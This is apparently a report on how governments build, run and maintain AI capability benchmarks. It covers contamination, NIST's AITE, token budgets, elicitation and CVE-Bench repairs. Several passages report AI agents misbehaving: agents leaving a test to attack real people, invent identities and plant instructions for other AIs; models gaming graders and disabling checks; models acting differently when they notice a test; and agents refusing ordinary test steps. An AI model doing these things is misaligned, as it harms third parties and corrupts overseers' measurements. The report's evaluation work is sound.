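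Xiao and Cheng's main finding is more reassuring. The rankings of 47 publicly released models on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all scores together. However, they tested older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Governments also often care more about absolute scores than rankings. If a commissioner considers a score of 75% concerning, a shared rise of 10 points could push several models past that threshold without changing their order.

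*GIM* (2026) provides a more recent measurement that includes frontier models. The benchmark has 615 public and 205 private items, and its builders estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on each set. The median gap was about 0.13 logits, or about 3 percentage points on an item that a model solves half the time. No model showed the consistent advantage on public items that contamination would produce.

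This result doesn't show that frontier models are generally free of contamination. If the public items had only recently gone online, the models had little chance to train on them. The builders also seem to have estimated how hard the items were from the same models' answers, so if every model had memorised the public items equally well, those items would have looked easier and most of the gap would have disappeared. The result is more useful as a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public items, the builders will have good reason to suspect a leak.

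### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST designed AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), its hosting programme, around sequestered data, which it keeps away from developers. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, a data provider gets careful measurements of leading models on its own task, and a model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data.

NIST posts the results of every submitted system along with the name of the organisation that submitted it. This discourages organisations from testing many versions of a system and publishing only the best result, which secret test items alone can't prevent. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the strongest.

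NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) divides the programme into four phases, without dates:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, and refines how it works with outside partners.
2. It accepts a small number and widens the range of tasks and scoring methods.
3. It accepts large numbers of both.
4. It continues to grow and adapts to new needs.

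In the early phases, NIST chooses data providers based on how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects from them. It tests models in the order they arrive. The first three tests all use images, and a lower score is better on each.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Estimate the probability that a measurement shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
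| Genomics | Decide whether all the listed genetic variants in a region are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the test images date from April 2026, so they can't be in the training data of any model that finished training earlier. Software labelled the images using established physics, and four experts independently checked the labels by eye.

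The example model did worse on this test than a model that ignored the image and gave each of the three answers a probability of one third, which would have an error of at most 0.22. It also did worse on the genomics test than a model that always answered "yes", which would have an average error rate of 0.5. The public safety score depends on how NIST weighs missed events against false alarms, so readers can't compare it directly with the other two.

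NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026. In mid-August, its *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open model from autumn 2025, and NIST does not seem to have posted any other results since. It is too early to tell whether developers will submit their best models to a test that publishes every score.

Keeping test items private also depends on where the submitted models run. Any model that works with NIST's interface can take part, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. If a developer kept its model on its own servers, NIST would have to send the images there, and the developer could log them, as in any other remote test.

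None of AITE's three tasks measures a dangerous capability such as cyberattack or weapons design, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on safety analysis. Its planned security also covers only unclassified data, so the most hazardous benchmarks would need a classified environment. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI, which runs the national security tests, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that its new agreements with developers supported testing in classified environments.

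### Should the items be public or private?

Developers can't easily train on test items that a government keeps private, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. Critics objected to this when CAISI used private tests on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Publishing the items lets anyone find mistakes in them, as Zhu and colleagues did in popular agent benchmarks, but it also lets any developer train on them.

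Truong and colleagues try to resolve this by separating a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (the construct and the evidence that the benchmark measures it). They want the content private and the design public, as with the SAT, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's long-running face recognition tests come close to this, with secret images and published protocols. By contrast, Stanford publishes nearly all the questions and model outputs from its HELM benchmark, which makes it easy to check but vulnerable to contamination.

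Neither complete openness nor complete secrecy suits a government very well. Some researchers favour complete openness because hidden items give an advantage to anyone with special access, and they would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. But constantly publishing new chemical or biological items could spread hazardous information. Other researchers think that models memorise so much that scores stay meaningful only if the items are kept completely secret, even if nobody else can reproduce the results. But if a regulator keeps everything secret, a developer has no way to challenge a bad result.

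Private content with public design is a better fit, but Truong and colleagues go too far in keeping the formula for combining item scores private. They draw on economic models in which people game a reward less when they don't know exactly how to earn it. But if the European AI Office restricted a model because of its score, the developer could reasonably demand to know how the office calculated it. The office could publish the formula and keep only the items secret.

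Governments sometimes also withhold information about the design. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November 2026 that the administration had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework. The administration had reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for information. Preventing contamination is a poor reason to withhold these documents unless they contain test items.

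Several intermediate designs let outsiders check something without seeing every item and its answer.

| Design | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions, private answers | Whether the questions are clear and relevant | A developer can pay experts to write the answers |
| Released sample | The quality of the sample | The builder may release only its best items |
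| Semi-private set, which developers' servers receive under no-retention terms | Scores for many closed models | A developer may log the items |
| Trusted auditor, who reads the items in confidence | The auditor's findings | Outsiders have to trust the auditor |

A released sample is much more informative if an auditor draws it at random. If specialists find no mistakes in 50 random items, probably no more than about 6% of the whole set is faulty. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the auditor and the developer load the test and the model into secure hardware, which runs the benchmark and publishes a signed result. Users can then verify that the result came from the stated model and test. But they can't tell from the signature whether the answer key is right, so a specialist still has to read the items.

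A commissioner can also combine these designs. It could divide 600 items at random, publish 50, use 350 for routine tests on developers' servers, and run the last 200 only in an enclave. The random split makes the sets about equally hard, so the 200 act as a twin set without anyone having to write more items. If a new model did much better on the 350 than on the 200, the commissioner would have good reason to suspect that someone had kept a copy of the 350 from an earlier test.

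## Running the benchmark so that others can repeat the result

Even if the items stay secret and the answer key is right, two teams can get very different scores for the same model. One team may let the model work for ten times as long, or give it a better tool for running code. To make a result repeatable, the tester has to record the run protocol, which covers every choice about how the model takes the test:

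- the exact model version, and who serves it, meaning whose computers it runs on
- the scaffold, with its prompts and tools
- the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write (a token is a word or part of a word)
- the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers
- the temperature, which controls how random the output is
- whether the developer's safeguards are on
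- the number of trials per item.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score every model in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A prompt that confuses a model is a poor test of its ability. Testers should also keep full logs, note the version of the code, and label each run as debugging, tuning or final. A second team may still get different answers, because a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, for example with how the provider groups requests.

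### The joint testing exercises

Some of the best public evidence on these settings comes from a joint test of AI agents by nine members of the Network. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore's institute led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the other on cyber security. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the cyber testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

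In the cyber strand, AISI, the European AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They all started with ten attempts per task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7, and gave the models a command line and a tool for running Python code. Each then changed different settings.

Most of the changes had no statistically clear effect. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to 62%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because the 5.5-point drop is about half the gap between the two models. Temperature had a clearer effect. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's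 closing findings wrongly attribute this decline to Model F.

Removing the Python tool lowered the scores less than one might expect, because Python was still installed and the models ran it from the command line instead. But on Intercode, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens as before, and Model F about 120 times as many. With a tight token budget, the same change could have lowered the scores much more.

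Faults in the test environment also affected the results. In one Intercode task, the model was told to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. Both models failed another task every time, probably because the virtual machine could not reach a file on the internet. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The models could still have solved many of these tasks another way, so the faults didn't necessarily cause the failures.

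A small trial run can catch errors like these before the tester pays for the full run. The tester runs a few items, reads the transcripts, checks that the logs are complete, fixes what is broken, and tries again with more items. If a server fails to start during the final run, the tester can repair it and repeat the attempt, but should leave a failure in the score if the model misunderstood the task.

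The exercise does not show how far two governments' results would differ on an identical test, because the institutes divided the variations among themselves. Seah and colleagues do not seem to have published the institutes' baseline scores side by side. A small clue comes from the other strand, where Canada's appendix gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1% and France's gives 60%. Singapore ran the main tests and the other countries marked answers in their own languages, so the difference may come from how the teams counted unclassifiable answers, or from France's extra runs.

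Translation is a larger source of differences. Canada's team found that the models often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi, because they had trouble using the translated tools. A country that tested only in Farsi could mistake this lack of skill for safer behaviour.

AISI announced that Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They do not seem to have published a comparison in which each country's team independently ran the same items on the same model. This would require few extra resources, since both teams already have access to the models. If the teams first used their own settings and then exchanged protocols, they could also distinguish discrepancies caused by different settings from those caused by mistakes in running the test.

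### How far the token budget moves a score

In the joint exercise, doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and both models had stopped improving before 1 million. This might suggest that 2.5 million tokens are enough. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, so a tester can't assume that a model that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more.

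Newer models make much better use of a large token budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular compared models released before and during November 2025. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and let the models summarise their earlier work so they could continue. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

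Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings, so another 5 points would require a budget of about 100 million tokens. A government that considers a 20% success rate alarming would be alarmed by this model if it stopped the test at 50 million tokens, but not if it stopped at 2 million.

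AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a change in a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, according to AISI, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. But a low budget clearly cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

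Using more tokens doesn't always improve results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more than the usual token budget on five public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
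| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already run them with large token budgets. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with a budget about 600 times as large. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies a lot between models.

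The scaffold also affected scores. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit new answers repeatedly and gave credit if any of them was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points if the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, but only 9 if it didn't. In many cyber tasks, an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked, so this feedback is realistic. Someone who asks a model for a chemical procedure gets no such feedback, so a score that includes it would exaggerate how much the model helps.

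Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit on small cyber tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 40 items would cost about $2,000 per model, whereas building the items would cost at least £120,000 at AISI's bounty rates.

A better reason to keep an old limit is to compare new results with old ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explained that AISI has continued to report time horizons at 2.5 million tokens for this reason. A tester can raise the limit and still report results at the old one, because one long run also shows what would have happened under any lower limit. If the log shows that a model found the flag after 8 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 10 million. The result for a lower limit may not be exact, since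 a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently.

The tester should then publish the whole curve, or at least scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The right maximum budget also depends on the risk model. A state could spend thousands of dollars on every attempt, while a petty criminal might give up after spending twenty dollars.

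### Model versions, safeguards and badly served models

A product name is not enough to identify a model. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges from start to finish. A team that recorded only "Mythos Preview" might have tested the earlier version and been unable to explain its lower score.

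The effect of reasoning effort is less predictable. The Network expects higher effort to cost more and to improve most scores, especially in advanced mathematics. But McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per response because scores on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peak at that length. Testers should try two or three levels on the tuning items and report the one they choose.

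Safeguards can change a score more abruptly. If a developer's filter blocks 8 of 40 items, the model can't score above 80% however capable it is. Testers should turn the filters off to measure what the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed the filters, and leave them on to measure what an ordinary customer can get. They may need to report both scores, because a minister who sees only the lower one could conclude that the model is weak when the filter was blocking its answers.

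A bad hosting setup is harder to notice because the model still writes fluent answers, only worse ones. The host may have rounded the model's parameters to save memory (quantisation), reduced the amount of text it can take in, or formatted the messages incorrectly. The risk is greatest when testers run an open-weight model themselves, but commercial providers can also serve the same model in different ways.

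The Network advises testers to run a few exploratory items and check that their results roughly match scores published by the developer or others. The check is a good idea, but the two to five items the Network suggests are too few. If a developer reports 80%, a model that is working properly should get about four of five items right, and three would be no cause for concern. A score of 70% on 200 items would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the tester would have good reason to investigate. Private benchmarks have no published scores, so the tester needs a public one for this check.

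It doesn't matter much if the model was trained on the public items, because the developer's copy was too and the two copies should still score the same. The tester has to use the developer's settings, including the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts. It should also choose a public benchmark with tasks about as long as its own, because a host that cuts off long texts may pass a test of short questions but cause an agent to fail three hours into a cyber range.

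The tester should trust a low score on a new benchmark only after this check. If the scores don't match, the tester can ask the developer for the exact settings or try a second provider. Both are much easier to do before the full run than after a government has told ministers that the model is weak.

### Elicitation and the price of keeping items apart

Testers can also use all these settings to improve a model's performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, such as asking the model to break a task into parts, generating several answers and picking the best, or having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI's researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot study, and report failed attempts as well as successful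 ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

How hard testers should try to raise a model's score depends on the attacker in the risk model. A skilled group might build its own scaffold, while an amateur would probably use the one that comes with the product. Testers can measure both, as long as they state which attacker each score represents.

If testers tuned on the same items they use for the final score, the score would be too high, because even among 20 equally good prompts, one will do best by luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets: 2–5 items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set until the tuning is complete.

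This division is very expensive for a bespoke benchmark. With 40 items, the tester might explore with 2, tune on 28 and report on 10. If the model solves 5 of the 10, its score is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly ±31 points (19% to 81%), which is too wide for most decisions. At the bounty's price of £3,000–15,000 per task, the commissioner would have paid £90,000–450,000 for the 30 items that don't count towards the score. To narrow the interval to ±10 points, the commissioner would need about 96 items for reporting and, at the same split, 384 in total, at a cost of £1.2–5.8 million.

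The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. It says this about very large benchmarks, which can use a smaller share of their items for tuning, but a small benchmark may have to do the same. With 2 items for exploring, 8 for tuning and 30 for reporting, the interval shrinks to about ±18 points, but eight items may not reveal every problem with the prompts or tools that hurts the model's performance.

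A better solution is to tune on different, cheaper items. These need the same format and tools as the real ones but don't have to be secret or have a human baseline. For the web item in the first section, old public CTFs would do. If no suitable public items exist, the commissioner could order 15 simple ones from the same builder. It could then report on all 40 bespoke items, with an interval of about ±15 points. The settings may suit the cheaper items slightly better than the real ones, which would make the score a little too low, but this seems acceptable in exchange for four times as many reporting items.

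If software does the tuning, the tester can also rotate the items. The tester divides the 40 items into four groups of ten, tunes on three groups and scores the fourth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. Every item then counts towards the result, and each is scored under settings that the software chose without seeing it. This takes four rounds of tuning, and the score measures the tuning method more than any one set of prompts. Rotation doesn't work well with human tuners, because they can't forget the items they saw in earlier rounds.

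Repeating items reduces uncertainty less reliably than adding new ones. If the model had an even chance on every item, ten attempts at each of ten items would reduce the interval from ±31 to about ±10 points. If it always solved five of the items and never solved the other five, the extra attempts would not narrow it, because the uncertainty would come entirely from which items the builder wrote. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per item is a reasonable default. After that, money is usually better spent on new items.

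### When agents act outside the test

Agents need some freedom to act in a realistic test, and AISI gave some of them too much. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026, during an experiment that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. The institute had completed 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

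In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other companies' AI systems to find. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

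Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures shouldn't be used as general rates of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This reuse also matters for the scores, since an agent that inherits an earlier agent's work is not making a fresh attempt.

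AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of the isolated machines they ran on. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

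AISI traced all of this to agents persistently pursuing the task, and could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) more bluntly described the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies. His description is probably closer to how the people affected would see it.

AISI's general security monitoring caught the data transfer, but AISI was not monitoring the test itself. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, though the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and finer network controls in its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also checking more carefully that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It plans an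 outside review by METR.

AISI's Engineering Playbook, a public guide to its testing infrastructure, already recommended matching containment to the risk of the work. But AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A commissioner that buys a range should therefore expect to reassess its containment for every new generation of models, even if the range hasn't changed.

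The commissioning agency can reduce the work of containment by writing requirements for it into the contract. The builder should list everything an agent needs from outside the range and supply local copies, so that the range works without the internet. The reference solution should also pass with the network closed, which would prove that an agent has no legitimate need to leave the range. If the risk model includes deceiving employees or tampering with shared software, the builder can add simulated employees and a private copy of a software-sharing site. The contract should settle who watches the runs, who can stop them, and who pays if an agent harms a third party.

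These measures make a range more expensive and perhaps less realistic. An agent that finds only a handful of websites may conclude that it is in a test, and the Network warns that models may behave differently when they notice such cues. Closing the range also changes the protocol, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable. The tester can estimate the difference by rerunning a few older, less capable models in the closed range and comparing their new scores with their old ones.

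## Finding faults in use, repairing them and paying for upkeep

The logs used to detect an agent leaving its test environment can also reveal that it got its score without doing the task properly. Checks made when a benchmark is delivered can't find every fault, because a stronger model may discover a shortcut that earlier models missed, and the software a test item relies on may change after the builder has stopped working on it. Someone has to keep reading transcripts, fix the faults they find, and decide which old results are still valid.

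### CAISI's search for cheating

In December 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its past logs. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the builder implemented it. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a rule. For example, CAISI had never told models not to look up the answers to Cybench's 40 challenges.

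Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into grader gaming and solution contamination, where the model finds the answer during the test. Solution contamination can affect even items newer than the model's training data, because the model may find a walkthrough online or a file the builder left on the machine. CAISI once found that agents could read a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to three language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each model also received the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each suspected case, the model returned a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

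CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and narrowed the rubric after people had checked the flagged cases. Having the intended solutions helped a lot, because CTF builders hide flags in many ways and the reviewers had mistaken some legitimate solutions for shortcuts. People then confirmed every successful case in the published figures.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a pass earned this way |
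|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. A tester can estimate how many they missed by reading a random sample of the passes that no reviewer flagged. If people read 300 of these and find no cheating, the share of all unflagged passes that involved cheating is probably below 1%.

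Suppose a model passes 250 of 1,000 attempts on CVE-Bench, for a reported success rate of 25%. If 48 of those passes, almost one in five, were undeserved because they came from crashing the server, removing them lowers the rate to 20.2%. On Cybench, removing undeserved passes would lower a 25% rate only to 24.7%.

Marking the 48 attempts as failures may be too harsh, though, because each ended when the server crashed, and nobody knows whether the model could have used the intended weakness. If CAISI found all the cheating, the rate without the shortcut would be between 20.2% and 25%.

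It would also be wrong to subtract 4.8 points from every model's score, because some models cheat more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by fitting its code to the tests, and found no such passes by the other four models. The figures are consistent with each of the five models attempting 498 tasks once, so o4-mini's five passes are 0.2% of all the logs but 1% of its own.

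On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem. Many other attempts to cheat failed. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench results tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests used to score their code, but the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring. Failed attempts are still worth recording because they show which protections maintainers need to keep.

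### Reading logs systematically

Log searches can also reveal scores that are too low, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The paper has authors from AISI, CAISI, METR, RAND and several other organisations. Its seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it, and analyse the results statistically. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs.

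In the example, the researchers ran Cybench ten times, and agents did unexpectedly badly. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then asked a language model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the model sometimes continued the challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

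To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's results. The sample should cover every category and include transcripts the scanner didn't flag. In their own example, they had one researcher label the sample because they considered refusal relatively objective. That judgement seems optimistic, since their scheme includes "indirect refusal", where the agent avoids the task without saying so. A second labeller would have shown how often two people disagree.

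They also suggest which transcripts to read first. A pass in very few steps may have come from a shortcut, while a run that hit its token limit or produced many tool errors may point to a broken item. A tester that later changes the language model behind the scanner has to validate the scanner again.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that the log also include what the scorer received, the rubric it used and its decision. A reader can then tell whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model caused a fault, and therefore who should fix it.

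Publishing logs lets other people help find faults. SWE-bench's maintainers host logs from the models on its public ranking. When users discovered that agents could read future versions of the code in a project's history, they could use these logs to measure how much this had affected the ranking. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a tester who keeps test items secret can get some of the same benefit by sharing the logs of a representative subset.

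### Models that notice the test

Even a correctly scored test can give a misleading result if the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. It might refuse a request that it would accept from an ordinary user, or perform worse than it could. Dubois and colleagues suggest scanning for this awareness by looking for words such as "scenario" or "roleplay" and mentions of safety testing.

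A word search gives only a rough idea of whether a model has recognised a test, because an agent that writes code will often use the word "test" for its own work, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The cue may also come from somewhere the builder did not think to look. In AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

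Rules against cheating can reveal to a model that it is being assessed, as both versions of CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench do. The old version said that the model's actions would be monitored and that it would "fail the interview" if it looked up an exploit. The new version warns that a crash by other means will count as a failure. Revealing the assessment may be acceptable in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has already been told to find a flag, but it could spoil a test of how a model responds to harmful requests.

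Testers can measure the effect of a cue by running the same items with and without it. If a model refuses 20% of requests without the cue and 35% with it, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, they should remove the cue and rerun the old tests. If they see no difference, they have learned only that this cue doesn't matter, because other signs of a test, present in both versions, may still affect the model's responses.

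### CVE-Bench from its first version to 2.1

CVE-Bench has had faults that raised its scores and, according to one critic, faults that lowered them. Researchers at the University of Illinois built it with contributions from the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and money from two philanthropic funders. It uses 40 critical weaknesses in web applications, selected from the US government's public database (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025, *CVE-Bench*). A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses.

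An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight effects, such as changing the database or logging in as the administrator. The best agents in the original study succeeded on 25% of tasks when given a description of the weakness and 13% when they had to find one themselves.

Setting up each application and reproducing the attack took 5–24 hours. For 40 items, that is 200–960 hours, or £20,000–192,000 at AISI's bounty rates. Running the whole benchmark cost less than $100 in the original study. A commissioner would be wasteful to abandon such a benchmark because of a few bad scorers.

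There were already signs in the original results that agents didn't always exploit the weaknesses the builders intended. The agent AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them. According to its logs, it had found easier weaknesses in the same applications. The builders counted these attempts as successes, which is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to break into a web application, but not if it is meant to measure the ability to exploit a particular weakness.

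The builders later checked the benchmark against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which some of them had helped write. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main faults. Three tasks required the agent to make the web application contact another server, but the scorer checked only that something had contacted it. An agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been hard for it by contacting the server directly. The server now accepts traffic only from the web application. In nine other tasks, the scorer passed agents if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never carried it out. Agents now have to extract specific data.

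Zhu and colleagues report that success rates fell by up to 10% after the first repair and up to 32.5% after the second. These figures probably describe relative falls or cover only some of the tasks. They can't be percentage points over the whole benchmark, because three tasks make up only 7.5% of the 40 and nine make up 22.5%. The same caution applies to the 33-point overestimate mentioned earlier for CVE-Bench.

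They also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one that let anyone open the administrator's page. The containers now generate new secret strings for each run. Other changes made the results more repeatable. For example, the scorer no longer starts before the application is ready.

CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. It rewrote the instructions to fix the faults it had found. The old instructions barred models from looking up "any additional information" about the weakness, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the application's source code, as human researchers do. Under the new instructions, models may do this but may not look up exploits or detailed analyses, and they must use the described weakness to cause the required effect.

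CAISI suggests that testers enforce a rule by finding and discarding the offending attempts by hand if violations are rare, and by adding a second scorer that checks for violations if they are common. CAISI has also restricted internet access. Its coding tests now run offline, while its cyber tests let models install software and visit a list of approved sites. A total ban would have blocked legitimate work, since models also used the internet to read documentation.

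In late 2025 CAISI was "working to adopt" version 2.0, and it does not seem to have announced that it has finished. The cyber results in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro come from a different benchmark. Even with version 2.0, CAISI may still need its new rule and its log reviews, because Zhu and colleagues list no fix for the generic server crashes that CAISI found.

Later changes make comparisons even harder. According to Starlog, a site that reviews software projects, version 2.1.0 stopped counting a file upload as a success and required the agent to run its own code on the server. Running code is closer to an attacker's goal, but the new rule changes what the benchmark measures, so scores from before and after it shouldn't be treated as one series.

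The newest complaint is that CVE-Bench underrates strong agents. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that some scorers crash after an attack disrupts the server, and that the software then records a failure. He ran the builders' own solution, which correctly passed, but when he then left one dead process on the server, the scorer crashed. Bulanek sells automated security tests and was evaluating an agent on the benchmark, so he has an interest in higher scores. He has not shown how many real successes the fault has hidden, and the maintainers don't seem to have confirmed the fault. But anyone with the public code can repeat his demonstration, and he has sent the maintainers a fix.

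His main recommendation, that the software should stop and report an error if a scorer crashes, is sound whatever the size of the effect. Faults that raise scores won't cancel out faults that lower them, because they affect different models and tasks.

### Large audits, and whether to keep a flawed series

Bigger and better-known benchmarks have had more faults than their users expected. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

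That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly might score only about 84%, unless it had memorised the solutions that the tests accept. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

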